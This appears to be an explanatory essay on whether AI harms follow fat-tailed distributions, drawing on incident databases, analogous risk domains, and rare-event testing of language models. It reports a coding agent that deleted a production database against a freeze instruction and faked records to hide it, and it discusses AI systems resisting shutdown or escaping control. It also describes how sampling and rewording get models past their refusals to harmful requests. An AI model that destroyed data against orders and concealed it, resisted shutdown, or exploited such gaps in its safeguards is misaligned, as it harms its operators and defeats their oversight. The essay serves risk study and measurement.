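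The increase from one passenger's refund to tens of millions of dollars is far larger than that, so some of it is probably real. But the later figures are sums that plaintiffs claim or might win, and the authors picked the cases. The starting point also exaggerates the trend. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, four years before the chatbot invented its refund policy, so the trend applies to language models and the work people now give them, not to AI in general.

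But usage grew about 350 per cent a year over the same period, so incidents per unit of use fell by roughly 80 per cent in two years. Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy, and the period they cover too short, for strong conclusions, and the fall may partly reflect users learning what the systems can't do. If both trends are right, though, AI incidents are becoming rarer per task but more severe, and the incident rate alone would not reflect the increase in severity.

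Trout and colleagues are more careful about tails in the text than in the heading. They write that losses "could become heavy-tailed" if little effort goes into controlling the largest risks, and they don't fit a distribution to any losses. They also have a commercial interest. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and many of the co-authors work for insurers and brokers, who gain if businesses fear large AI losses and believe that insurance can cover them. That interest may have influenced which lawsuits they present as a trend, but it doesn't affect the figures on provider concentration.

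### What incident databases record

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates each incident from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents are rated 1 and only 10 are rated 5. Because the ratings are ordinal, a 5 is worse than a 4 by an unknown amount, so this pattern doesn't establish a fat tail even though it looks like one.

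About 1 incident in 150 has the top rating for financial harm. If we assume a power law from rating 1 to rating 5, the exponent α depends entirely on how much more harm a 5 represents than a 1. We don't know that amount, but we can calculate α for various guesses.

| Cost at which rating 5 starts, as a multiple of the cost at which rating 1 starts | Implied α |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 1.1 |
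| 1,000 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 |

The same 1,498 incidents could therefore come from a distribution with a finite variance or from one with an infinite mean. The top rating is also open-ended, so losses of $50 million and $50 billion could both be rated 5. The Hill estimator needs the ratios between the largest losses, which can't be recovered from the ratings if those losses all got a 5.

Giudici and colleagues use concentration indices, which measure how unevenly the incidents are spread over the five ratings and don't estimate a tail. With incomes, a high concentration index means that a few people have most of the money. Here, environmental harm scores highest, ahead of financial harm and privacy, because nearly all incidents have the same low rating for it. Giudici and colleagues warn that high values don't indicate greater severity.

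Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, rate the severity of 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2014 and 2025. They class 33 as negligible, 39 as minor, 3 as substantial and none as severe, so 96 per cent fall into the two lowest categories. The ratings come from a data field about national security, so a fatal incident can be rated below severe. The list includes a driver's death in a Tesla in 2016 and the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber car, and neither is rated severe. Two of the three substantial incidents were not crashes. One involved a navigation app that directed drivers towards wildfires, and the other involved allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its software.

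Abraham and colleagues also gave the four categories weights of 1, 3, 10 and 50. The number of incidents showed no trend over time, while the weighted total showed a slight and statistically doubtful rise. Different weights could have strengthened or removed that rise.

Press coverage adds another distortion. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report every collision, so Abraham and colleagues could compare the press-based database with a nearly complete count. The monthly numbers from the two sources were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12. When the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023, its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to nearly zero, but incidents in the press-based database rose because journalists were writing about Cruise.

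The worst problem for a tail estimate is that bigger incidents are more likely to make the news. Suppose the true tail exponent α is 1.5, and an incident that is ten times as costly is three times as likely to be reported. The incidents in the database will then have an exponent of about 1, so a harm with a finite mean will appear to have an infinite one. This distortion disappears among incidents large enough that journalists report all of them, but there may be very few AI incidents that large.

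Collecting more news reports doesn't solve these problems. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) searched hundreds of millions of news records for AI incidents and used a language model to extract the details. Its dataset is far larger than the others, but it also records severity as a category. A few dozen incidents with audited costs would be more useful for estimating α.

### The closest thing to a fitted tail

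In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) asked 21 language models 10,000 factual questions each, scored the severity of error in each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (a confident fabrication), and fitted five kinds of distribution to each model's errors. A pure power law was not the best fit for any model. The best fit was a stretched exponential, which falls more slowly than an exponential but faster than any power law, for 13 models, a power law with a cutoff for four, and a plain exponential for four.

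These results can't settle whether AI harms have fat tails, because the scale stops at 4. Wang says that claims about the far tail are "not available" on such a scale. The scores also measure how wrong an answer is, not how much harm it causes. A wild fabrication that nobody believes may do less damage than a small error in a drug dose.

Still, one result suggests that two systems can make errors equally often but differ greatly in how severe those errors are. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both had an error rate of 58.6 per cent, but the share of their errors above a given score fell at very different rates as the score rose. Wang measures this rate with a slope that seismologists use for earthquakes, and it was 0.66 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 1.12 for Ministral-14B. If each extra point on the scale meant ten times as much harm, these slopes would be tail exponents, and the expected harm would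 be infinite for DeepSeek-V3.2 and finite for Ministral-14B. If each point meant a hundred times as much harm, both exponents would halve and both means would be infinite. Nobody has measured how much harm a point represents, so the earlier problem with ordinal ratings remains.

A model of AI risk may include a fat tail only because one was assumed. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025), for example, models a warehouse that replaces its picking process with an AI-driven robot. The paper starts from data on ordinary mechanical automation, then adds a small probability of an extreme failure drawn from a fat-tailed distribution. Experts choose both that probability and the fatness of the tail, and can revise them as data come in. This is a reasonable way to explore what a fat tail would imply, but the output is not evidence that the tail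 is fat. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, is stricter and allows a tail figure only where there is a defensible loss distribution.

### Exponents from related domains

Other kinds of harm are better documented. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2024) lists many published tail exponents, including some for banks' operational losses, which come from errors, fraud and failed systems. These losses are perhaps the closest match to the harm AI agents could do inside a company.

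| Harm | Unit | Data | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data breaches (Maillart and Sornette) | identities lost | breaches known by 2008 | 0.7 ± 0.1 |
| Cyber events with several victims (Henderson and colleagues) | victims | over 150 events | 0.74 |
| Nuclear incidents (*Exploring the limits of safety analysis*) | dollars | 125 events, 1957–2011 | about 0.7 above $30 million |
| Operational losses at banks (Chen and colleagues) | dollars | over 40,000 losses in eight business lines | 0.7 to 1.2 |
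| Terrorist attacks (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch) | deaths | over 10,000 attacks | about 1.4 |

Four of the five rows include exponents below 1, but the evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. Chen and colleagues were collecting examples of infinite means, so their list isn't a fair sample of all hazards. They add that we can never be sure any real data come from a distribution with an infinite mean. Six of the eight bank business lines had an exponent below 1, but only two were significantly below 1.

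The nuclear estimate is more convincing than its sample size suggests, because the researchers split the record into five periods of 25 events and found a similar exponent in each. But with only 25 events per period, the standard error of each exponent is at least 0.14, so they could easily have missed a gradual change from 0.7 to 0.9. Exponents do change, even when the type of harm stays the same. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch found that the exponent for terrorism drifted between about 0.75 and 1.75 over the decades, crossing 1, the boundary between an infinite and a finite mean.

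If AI accidents and attacks resemble these domains, an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.4 is a sensible first guess. That range suggests that a thin tail is unlikely for harms that can spread, but it barely constrains the expected harm. Cutting off the tail at some maximum loss would give a finite mean, but Chen and colleagues warn that the results often vary greatly with the method chosen.

### Reasons to expect thinner tails

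*Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) models AI subscriptions as insurance policies, in which the provider collects a fixed fee and pays for an unpredictable amount of computing. Some services stop when a customer reaches a usage cap. The provider's cost per customer then can't exceed the cap, and its total cost can't exceed the sum of all the caps, even if demand has a fat tail.

But a cap on computing limits what the provider spends, which may have little to do with the harm its customers suffer. A coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database after being told to freeze all changes, then faked about 4,000 records to cover it up. Deleting a database takes very little computing. Caps would help more against harms that need a lot of computing, such as an agent sending millions of fraudulent messages, though an attacker could get around them by opening many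 accounts. Limiting what an agent is allowed to do seems more promising than limiting how much it can compute.

People also react to harm. Uber suspended its tests within nine days of the pedestrian's death, and Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Both companies reacted after the harm was done, so they reduced the number of later accidents rather than the size of the first one. Reacting thins the tail only if people do it while the harm is still growing, as some companies did during the NotPetya attack.

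Market concentration makes shared defects more dangerous, but it also makes failures easier to respond to and may make misuse easier to stop. A provider that serves a third of the market can withdraw a faulty model from all its users at once. Nobody can do this with software that people have already downloaded. Abraham and colleagues estimate that the risk from deepfakes, adjusted for media attention and the availability of tools, rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of their data. They attribute this to the fact that nobody could recall the tools.

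Another argument is that losses level off as the number of victims grows, which could make the mean of cyber losses finite. But the studies of cyber losses that Chen and colleagues cite give exponents of 0.6 to 0.7, no higher than those for identities or victims. The argument also can't apply to deaths, because there the number of victims is itself the harm.

Digital damage is often reversible, too. Tom Johansmeyer, a researcher cited in an Actuarial Review article, argues that this gives cyber events a lower ceiling on damage than other disasters that strike many people at once. A company can restore its files from a backup much faster than a city can rebuild after a flood. According to the article, this argument may be weaker for language models. ChatGPT reportedly told a Norwegian man that he had murdered his children, and OpenAI could apparently block the false statement but not erase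 it. That example concerns one person's reputation, though, and doesn't show that a large AI disaster would be irreversible.

AI harms so far have been numerous but mostly small. Insurance Thought Leadership's *AI Risk Is Rising Fast* reports that AI rose from tenth to second place in the insurer Allianz's 2026 survey of business risks, while insurance losses remained surprisingly low. This is weaker evidence against fat tails than it seems, because losses with a fat tail usually look mild until the first giant event. Insurers may also be paying for AI losses without knowing it. According to Trout and colleagues, as of March 2026 over 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that didn't mention AI.

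### Which AI harms probably have fat tails

The tail is probably thin, or at least limited to a fairly low maximum, when a single bad answer harms a single person. Wrong medical advice can kill the person who follows it, but the harm doesn't spread to others. Such harms could add up to a terrible total, but their average can still be estimated from ordinary records if someone keeps them. The maximum harm is much larger when an AI system can move a large bank's money.

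Defects in a major provider's model are likely to cause large correlated losses. Their size depends more on how many clients share the model and how quickly the provider can withdraw it than on any tail exponent. For now, the harm from AI-assisted fraud seems to come from the number of victims, who each lose a limited amount.

The case for a fat tail is strongest for attacks that spread on their own. Cyber events and pandemics both appear to have tail exponents below 1, and AI could make either more frequent even if it didn't change their severity. These exponents come from attacks and outbreaks that mostly had nothing to do with AI, so they are a reason to plan for a fat tail in harms from AI, but they don't measure that tail.

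No related domain provides a tail exponent for harms from an AI system that escapes human control. The formula for spreading errors assumes that people stop them at a constant rate h, however large they have grown. If a system got better at resisting shutdown as it spread, h would fall as the harm grew, and the tail would be fatter than any power law fitted to the system's smaller failures.

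## Whether small AI incidents say anything about a catastrophe

Anyone who extrapolates the tail of recorded incidents to a future catastrophe assumes that small and large events come from the same process, and that this process won't change during the forecast period.

For some hazards, it is reasonable to assume that small and large events follow the same distribution. *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (Sornette, 2009) describes, and then argues against, the standard view that a great earthquake is a small one that didn't stop growing. Some AI accidents could grow this way too, such as when a wrong figure passes from one agent to the next. It is much less clear that a chatbot inventing a refund policy belongs to the same distribution as an AI system escaping human control.

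### From a 6 per cent chance of extinction to 239 per cent

In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one forecaster guessed that AI has a 30 per cent chance of causing human extinction, and that superintelligent AI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving within ten years. A critic multiplied these to get a 6 per cent chance of extinction within ten years. The critic then used an exponent of 1.6, taken from studies of deaths in war, to calculate that a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity is 10^1.6, or 39.8, times as likely as one that kills everyone. The smaller catastrophe would then have a 239 per cent chance of happening within ten years, which is impossible, so the critic concluded that the 6 per cent was much too high.

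The calculation uses a density exponent, 1.6, where it should use the tail exponent, which is one smaller. With a tail exponent of 0.6, the result drops from an impossible 239 per cent to 24 per cent. The 1.6 comes from *how bad could a war get*, a post on the same forum that averages estimates from six papers and a book, ranging from 1.35 to 1.74. According to the post, the mean is infinite when this exponent is below 2, which identifies it as the density exponent. Wars are also not the only possible comparison. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* finds that, among catastrophes that killed at least 1 per cent of the population, the probability is roughly inversely proportional to the death rate, which means a tail exponent of about 1.

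| Tail exponent | Where it comes from | Chance that a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity kills everyone | Implied chance of such a catastrophe within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | density exponent for wars, used by mistake | 2.5% | 239% |
| 1 | historical catastrophes | 10% | 60% |
| 0.6 | battle deaths in wars | 25% | 24% |

So the 6 per cent is possible, even if one accepts the comparison with war. But 24 per cent is more than the forecaster's 20 per cent chance that superintelligent AI arrives, so some of these catastrophes would have to come from weaker systems or other causes.

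The forecaster rejected the comparison, arguing that superintelligent AI would kill either everyone or no one. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills about a tenth of humanity in the next ten years at roughly 1 in 1,000, and gave the example of a country that hands its nuclear arsenal to an AI system. Together, these estimates imply that about 98 per cent of AI catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity kill everyone. A power law would need a tail exponent of about 0.007 to produce that share, far below any exponent estimated for wars or epidemics.

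The critic has to assume that AI catastrophes of every size follow a power law with the same exponent as battle deaths, and that this power law holds all the way to extinction. The second assumption is doubtful even for wars. *how bad could a war get* cites the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, whose fitted power law gives each war a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people, or about 1.2 per cent by 2100 if a new war starts every two years. One reader objected that a war would be unlikely to continue once 90 per cent of people were dead. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (Grilo, 2024) reports "astronomically low" yearly probabilities from earlier work that fitted 111 types of distribution to deaths in wars and terrorist attacks. Estimates can therefore range from about 1 per cent a century to practically zero, depending on the curve chosen.

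The forecaster has to assume that outcomes between the two extremes are very unlikely. An AI system could start a war in a failed attempt to take control, or people could regain control after hundreds of millions had died. The forecaster may have good reasons for this assumption, but they would concern how AI systems gain and lose power, and counting small incidents can't confirm or refute them.

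The critic also fitted a power law to forecasts of small AI catastrophes and got a 0.004 per cent chance of extinction before 2100. The forecaster correctly replied that even someone 99 per cent confident in that model should worry mostly about the 1 per cent chance that it is wrong. If an alternative model puts the chance of extinction at 6 per cent, giving it a weight of 1 per cent adds 0.06 percentage points to the overall estimate, which is 15 times the critic's figure. The critic's estimate therefore depends on being nearly certain that the same process produces AI catastrophes of every size.

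### Dragon kings

The physicist Didier Sornette calls an extreme event a "dragon king" if it has its own mechanism, usually some form of self-amplification, that makes it larger or more frequent than expected from the tail of smaller events. "King" refers to royal fortunes, which can lie far above the power law that describes everyone else's wealth.

The sizes of French cities, for example, follow a power law with an exponent near 1, but Paris is several times larger than this law predicts, which Sornette attributes to centuries of centralised government. Another example is materials under constant stress, which give off small bursts of sound as tiny cracks form. The energies of these bursts follow a power law, but the final rupture releases many times more energy than the largest burst before it, so extrapolating from the bursts would badly underestimate the rupture.

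In finance, dragon kings can disappear from daily data because one large crash is recorded as several smaller falls. A one-day fall of 10 per cent in the Nasdaq index happens about once in four years, or 1,000 trading days. If daily falls were independent, three of them in a row would happen about once in 4 million years, yet crashes of that size have happened repeatedly in recent decades. Sornette and Anders Johansen therefore counted each unbroken run of losses as one event. About 99 per cent of the runs fitted a single distribution, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the remaining few came from it too.

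The same could happen with AI incidents. If one faulty model caused failures at 500 firms and a database listed them as 500 separate incidents, the largest event in the record would look like a month with unusually many small ones. Anyone looking for a dragon king has to group incidents by cause first, as Henderson and colleagues did with insurance claims.

A system can also start producing dragon kings when its parts become more tightly connected. Sornette describes an experiment in which researchers gave rats a drug that strengthens the connections between neurons and causes seizures. In nine rats on lower doses, the energy of the seizures followed a power law. In 19 rats on the highest tolerable doses, the power law remained, but there was also a bump of very large seizures. AI agents that share models and act on one another's outputs are also becoming more tightly connected. We don't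 know whether their failures would change in the same way, but if they did, a record from the loosely connected period would not show the bump of very large failures.

### What data would reveal one

Fat tails can produce enormous events on their own, so a single one isn't enough to show that a dragon king exists. In an exact power law, the chance that the largest event is at least r times the second largest is r^(-α), however many events there are. This chance is 5 per cent for a ratio of about 7 when α is 1.5, 20 when α is 1, and 72 when α is 0.7. If AI losses have a tail like that of data breaches, the worst loss could be 50 times the next worst without giving much reason to suspect a separate mechanism.

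Better tests use the whole tail. Pisarenko and Sornette (2011) designed one that assumes ordinary events follow a power law but doesn't require knowing the exponent. It can detect a single anomalous event among a few tens of observations. In *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails*, Wheatley and Sornette (2015) found significant outliers among nuclear accidents, financial crashes and epidemics, but warned that such tests are highly sensitive to the distribution assumed for ordinary events. If that distribution is wrong, the test may flag an ordinary event as an outlier.

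How data are selected can also create an apparent dragon king. Some seismologists see more large earthquakes on individual faults, such as the San Andreas fault in California, than the smaller ones would predict. Others reply that the excess disappears across the surrounding region as a whole. An analyst who looked only at the AI company with the worst accident could create an apparent dragon king in the same way.

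The evidence from nuclear power is stronger. *Of disasters and dragon kings*, which uses a data set twice the size of the previous best, finds a separate regime of runaway disasters in both the cost of accidents and the radiation released. Even a very fat-tailed distribution can therefore underestimate the worst accidents, since the power law described earlier for nuclear losses already had an infinite mean.

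All these tests need at least one dragon king in the data. Before the first one occurs, the only evidence comes from understanding the mechanism or spotting a warning sign. According to Sornette, the European aerospace industry routinely listens to the cracking of rocket pressure tanks under rising stress to judge when they would fail. Engineers can check these predictions by testing many similar tanks. In *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), Sornette also reports successful warnings before the 2006 peak in US house prices and several falls in Chinese share prices, but a list of successes doesn't show how many warnings were wrong.

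For AI, the most useful small incidents would be those in which investigators recorded how the harm grew, which safeguards failed and what finally stopped it. Researchers could use twenty such records to check whether larger incidents were harder to stop, which they couldn't do with a thousand records that gave only a date and a severity rating. If larger incidents were harder to stop, that would be a reason to expect a fatter tail than the incident sizes suggest.

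### When the process changes within months

Even if small and large AI failures shared a mechanism, the models, their uses and their safeguards would keep changing. METR, an outside evaluator, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this means the last year brought roughly two years of progress at the earlier pace.

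The size of the speed-up is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the benchmark analysis, and 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

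Faster AI progress shortens the time for which old incidents remain relevant, even if better safeguards keep harm from increasing. Suppose an insurer uses only incidents from the last two years because AI has changed too much since earlier ones. If progress doubles in speed, the same amount of change takes one year, so the insurer can use only one year of incidents. Growing use of AI may produce enough new incidents to replace those lost, but the new ones will also go out of date sooner.

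In an invented example, 20 incidents a year exceed a threshold, and the tail exponent falls in equal steps from 2 in the first year to 1 in the fifth. An analyst who pools all 100 incidents gets a Hill estimate of about 1.4, with a standard error of 0.14. The table shows the chance that an incident above the threshold is at least 1,000 times the threshold.

| Basis for the estimate | Chance |
|---|---|
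| Hill estimate from the pooled incidents | 1 in 17,000 |
| True average over the five years | 1 in 4,100 |
| True chance in the fifth year | 1 in 1,000 |
| True chance in the sixth year, if the trend continues | 1 in 180 |

The pooled estimate isn't right for any recent year, or even for the average of the five. More incidents from the same years would narrow the error bar around 1.4 without correcting the estimate. If better safeguards had made the tail thinner instead, pooling would overstate the danger. Using only the fifth year avoids mixing different years but leaves just 20 incidents, so the two-standard-error range for the same chance runs from about 1 in 45 to 1 in 22,000.

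Conditions may also change again before there is enough data to detect the first change in the tail. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, found that wars with at least 5 million deaths have happened about once every 93 years. Even if that rate stayed the same, there would be about a 50% chance of going 60 years without such a war, so a gap of that length can't show that the world has become more peaceful. They found no trend in the number of large wars since 1500, which gives them some justification for pooling five centuries of data, though they don't claim that all wars have the same causes. Five years of AI incident data couldn't be pooled on the same grounds.

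A change can also be sudden. In Perrier's model, losses are zero or small until some quantity, such as the computing power used for training or the intensity of attacks on a system, passes a critical value. Above that value, the loss has a fat tail. As long as every system stays below it, the record of incidents looks the same whether crossing it would cause a billion dollars in damage or kill a billion people. Perrier recommends monitoring the quantity and keeping it away from the critical value, which is good advice if anyone can identify that value.

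The paper contains no data from AI systems, and its fat tail depends heavily on its assumptions. In its main example, the loss grows from zero as a power of the distance by which a quantity exceeds its critical value. The losses follow a power law only if that quantity has a power-law tail.

Sudden changes are also hard to recognise when they happen. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had extensive access to private data, which most people who compile incident records lack.

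### What a ceiling on deaths does to the tail

A power law has no upper limit, so it gives some probability to catastrophes that kill more people than are alive. With a tail exponent of 0.6, about two-thirds of the probability of a death toll above 4 billion comes from tolls above 8 billion, which are impossible. The critic in the forum discussion argued that power laws therefore tend to overestimate the risk of extinction.

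Cirillo and Taleb deal with the ceiling by stretching the data. Let H be the world's population, L the smallest death toll in the analysis and Y the death toll of an event. They replace Y with

Z = L - H ln[(H - Y)/(H - L)].

If L is tiny and H is 8 billion, the formula turns a toll of 80 million into 80.4 million, so it hardly changes the events in the record. It turns 4 billion into 5.5 billion, 7.2 billion into 18.4 billion, and 8 billion into infinity. Because the transformed tolls have no upper limit, Cirillo and Taleb can fit a generalized Pareto distribution to them. That distribution may have an infinite mean, but they then convert it back to real deaths, which can't exceed H, so the resulting mean is finite. They call it the shadow mean because it includes events too large and rare to appear in the record.

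They applied this to 565 conflicts from the first century to 2015, with deaths rescaled to today's population. The shape parameter ξ was 1.59, equivalent to a tail exponent of 0.63. For conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths, the recorded mean was 17.7 million and the shadow mean was 36.9 million, though the formula and parameters they print give 30.5 million. In their other figures for war deaths, cited earlier, the estimated mean is more than three times the recorded one, so the size of the correction is uncertain. The exact ceiling matters less, since raising it from 7.2 to 9 billion increased the shadow mean by only 9 per cent.

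Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, did the same for 72 epidemics since 429 BC and found a tail exponent of 0.62. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, they report a shadow mean of 20.1 million, compared with a recorded mean of 13.9 million. The 20.1 million looks like a mistake, because their formula gives it only with a scale parameter that already allows for the 65 per cent of epidemics below the threshold. With the scale they fitted to epidemics above the threshold, the formula gives about 57 million.

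A finite mean can still be very uncertain. The estimate of ξ for epidemics is 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. Varying ξ by one standard error either way, with the scale fixed, gives shadow means from about 14 million to about 150 million. Cirillo and Taleb checked that ξ stays above 1 when they alter each death toll by up to 20 per cent, but this tests sensitivity to errors in the historical records, not to the choice of distribution. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) reanalysed the data and found that a truncated lognormal, which has no fat tail, fits them equally well.

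The data also can't show what happens near the ceiling, because no war in the record killed more than 19 per cent of the world's population. The table gives the chance that a catastrophe that kills at least 10 per cent of humanity kills at least 90 per cent, using a tail exponent of 0.6 and three ways of dealing with death tolls larger than the world's population.

| Treatment of death tolls above the world's population | Chance of killing at least 90% |
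|---|---|
| Count them as extinction | 27% |
| Use Cirillo and Taleb's formula | 16% |
| Remove them and rescale the rest | 2% |

The three versions are almost identical over the range of past wars and epidemics, so choosing between them requires knowing how a disaster develops after it has killed most people. A war might end because the armies have collapsed, and an epidemic might run out of people to infect. Cirillo and Taleb's formula gives the death of everyone a probability of exactly zero, because that outcome corresponds to an infinite value of Z. Their method therefore can't test the forecaster's claim that superintelligent AI would kill everyone or no one, since it rules out the first possibility whatever the data.

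## Whether testing AI systems can supply the missing data

A developer can run the same AI model millions of times before releasing it, whereas nobody can rerun the last five centuries to see how many wars they produce on average. Repeated tests of a model also satisfy two assumptions that are doubtful for incident records. The model stays the same between runs unless someone changes it, and the runs are independent if each starts afresh with new random numbers.

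### How many runs a rare failure takes

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a failure rate is below p takes about 3/p runs without a failure, by the same calculation as for years without a disaster. For a rate of one in a million, this means three million runs. If one failure occurs, the same bound takes about 4.7 million runs in total. Measuring the rate to within about 10 per cent takes around 100 failures, or 100 million runs if the true rate is one in a million.

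A large company can afford to generate three million short chatbot answers. Running an agent three million times, at $10 of computing per task, would cost $30 million, and someone would still have to check the results.

Popular services also need very low failure rates. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure rate of one in a million means 2,500 failures a day. Showing that the service fails less than once a day on average would take 7.5 billion runs without a failure, which is three days' worth of messages.

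### Repeating the same request

A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request 9,999 times and comply the next time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. The requests used no jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get around a model's refusals. Another model judged the answers. The table compares the results from one answer per request, with the model always picking the most likely next word, and from 10,000 answers per request, with words picked partly at random.

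| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of this increase could come from the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63 per cent of requests, even if the model never failed. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests the judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers, so most of the 74 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B is probably real. But measuring rates of one in a million requires a judge that wrongly flags harmless answers even less often.

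### Importance sampling

Plain sampling spends nearly all its runs on harmless answers. Importance sampling draws answers from an altered version of the model that fails much more often, then corrects for the alteration. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x, and q(x) the probability that the altered model gives it. Testers can calculate both, because a language model assigns a probability to every word it might produce. With k answers from the altered model, the estimated failure rate of the original is

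(1/k) × the sum of h(x) × p(x)/q(x) over the k answers,

where h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. An answer that the altered model gives 5,000 times as often as the original therefore counts as only 1/5,000 of a failure.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 runs and the altered one does so half the time. In 500 runs, the altered model gives about 250 harmful answers, each with a weight of 1/5,000. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. If the original model were run 500 times instead, it would have a 95 per cent chance of giving no harmful answers.

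Angell and colleagues report that this method can estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and that it generally matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They checked it against 10,000 plain samples per request and left out requests for which those samples contained no failure. A request with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 37 per cent chance of being left out, and one with a rate of 1 in a million is almost always left out. So the comparison supports the method down to about 1 in 10,000, but provides little evidence about much lower rates.

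The method can also fail without warning. Suppose the original model gives harmful answers as prose and as computer code, each once in 20,000 runs. The altered model gives harmful prose half the time, but harmful code only once in a million runs. Nearly every batch of 500 samples then contains no harmful code and gives an estimate close to 1 in 20,000, half the true rate. About one batch in 2,000 contains harmful code, and because that sample has a weight of 50, the estimate jumps to 10 per cent. The average over all batches is correct, but a tester with one batch will almost certainly get an answer that is too low. The average of a fat-tailed sample has the same problem.

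Liu and colleagues re-tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B and found average errors of 31, 44 and 129 per cent in three categories of harm. These errors may overstate the method's weakness, because their altered model was probably badly tuned. In two of the three categories, it gave harmful answers less often than the original. Their own method samples only the original model. It pauses partway through a batch of answers, drops some that look harmless, continues several copies of those that seem likely to turn harmful, and weights the results to correct for this selection. Its errors in the same categories were 14 to 26 per cent.

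Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) report the lowest rates that anyone has checked carefully, in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They estimated the probabilities of more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose true probabilities they could work out independently. For one family of events with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, their version of importance sampling was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the work of preparing the altered model. On the smaller of their two models, 95 per cent of estimates for such events fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth. For example, an event with a true probability of 1 in 100 million would usually get an estimate between 1 in 1.6 billion and 1 in 6 million.

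A factor of 16 is very good for an event that rare, and far better than anything available for wars or cyber catastrophes. But the two models were small by current standards, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Yang and colleagues also chose events they could verify, and verification is much harder for something like an agent deleting a company's backups.

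### The same request in other words

All these estimates are for a fixed input, and small changes to the input can change them greatly. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models being tested. For one question about spreading xenophobia, rewording raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated rate of harmful answers from about 1 in 8 million to 28 per cent.

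This compares the original wording with the worst of 25 alternatives, so the typical shift is smaller. The estimate of 1 in 8 million is far too low to check with 10,000 plain samples. But plain sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produce harmful answers quickly. Shifts of several orders of magnitude were also common enough that the rate for one wording is a poor predictor of the rate for another.

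The worst wordings can therefore account for most of the overall rate. If 1 user in 1,000 used the wording with the 28 per cent rate, the average over all users would be at least 2.8 in 10,000, about 2,000 times the rate for the original wording. A tester who tried only the original wording would miss nearly all the risk, however many times they ran it.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how likely each of a few hundred prompts is to produce a bad answer. They then use extreme value theory, as hydrologists do for floods, to forecast the highest such probability among tens of thousands of prompts.

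In an invented example, the worst 1 per cent of prompts have at least a one-in-a-million (10^(-6)) chance of producing a bad answer, and the worst 0.1 per cent have at least a 1-in-10,000 (10^(-4)) chance. The size of the exponent falls from 6 to 4, or by a third, when prompts become ten times rarer. The method assumes that it keeps falling by the same fraction each time prompts become ten times rarer.

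| Rarity of the prompt | Chance of a bad answer |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |

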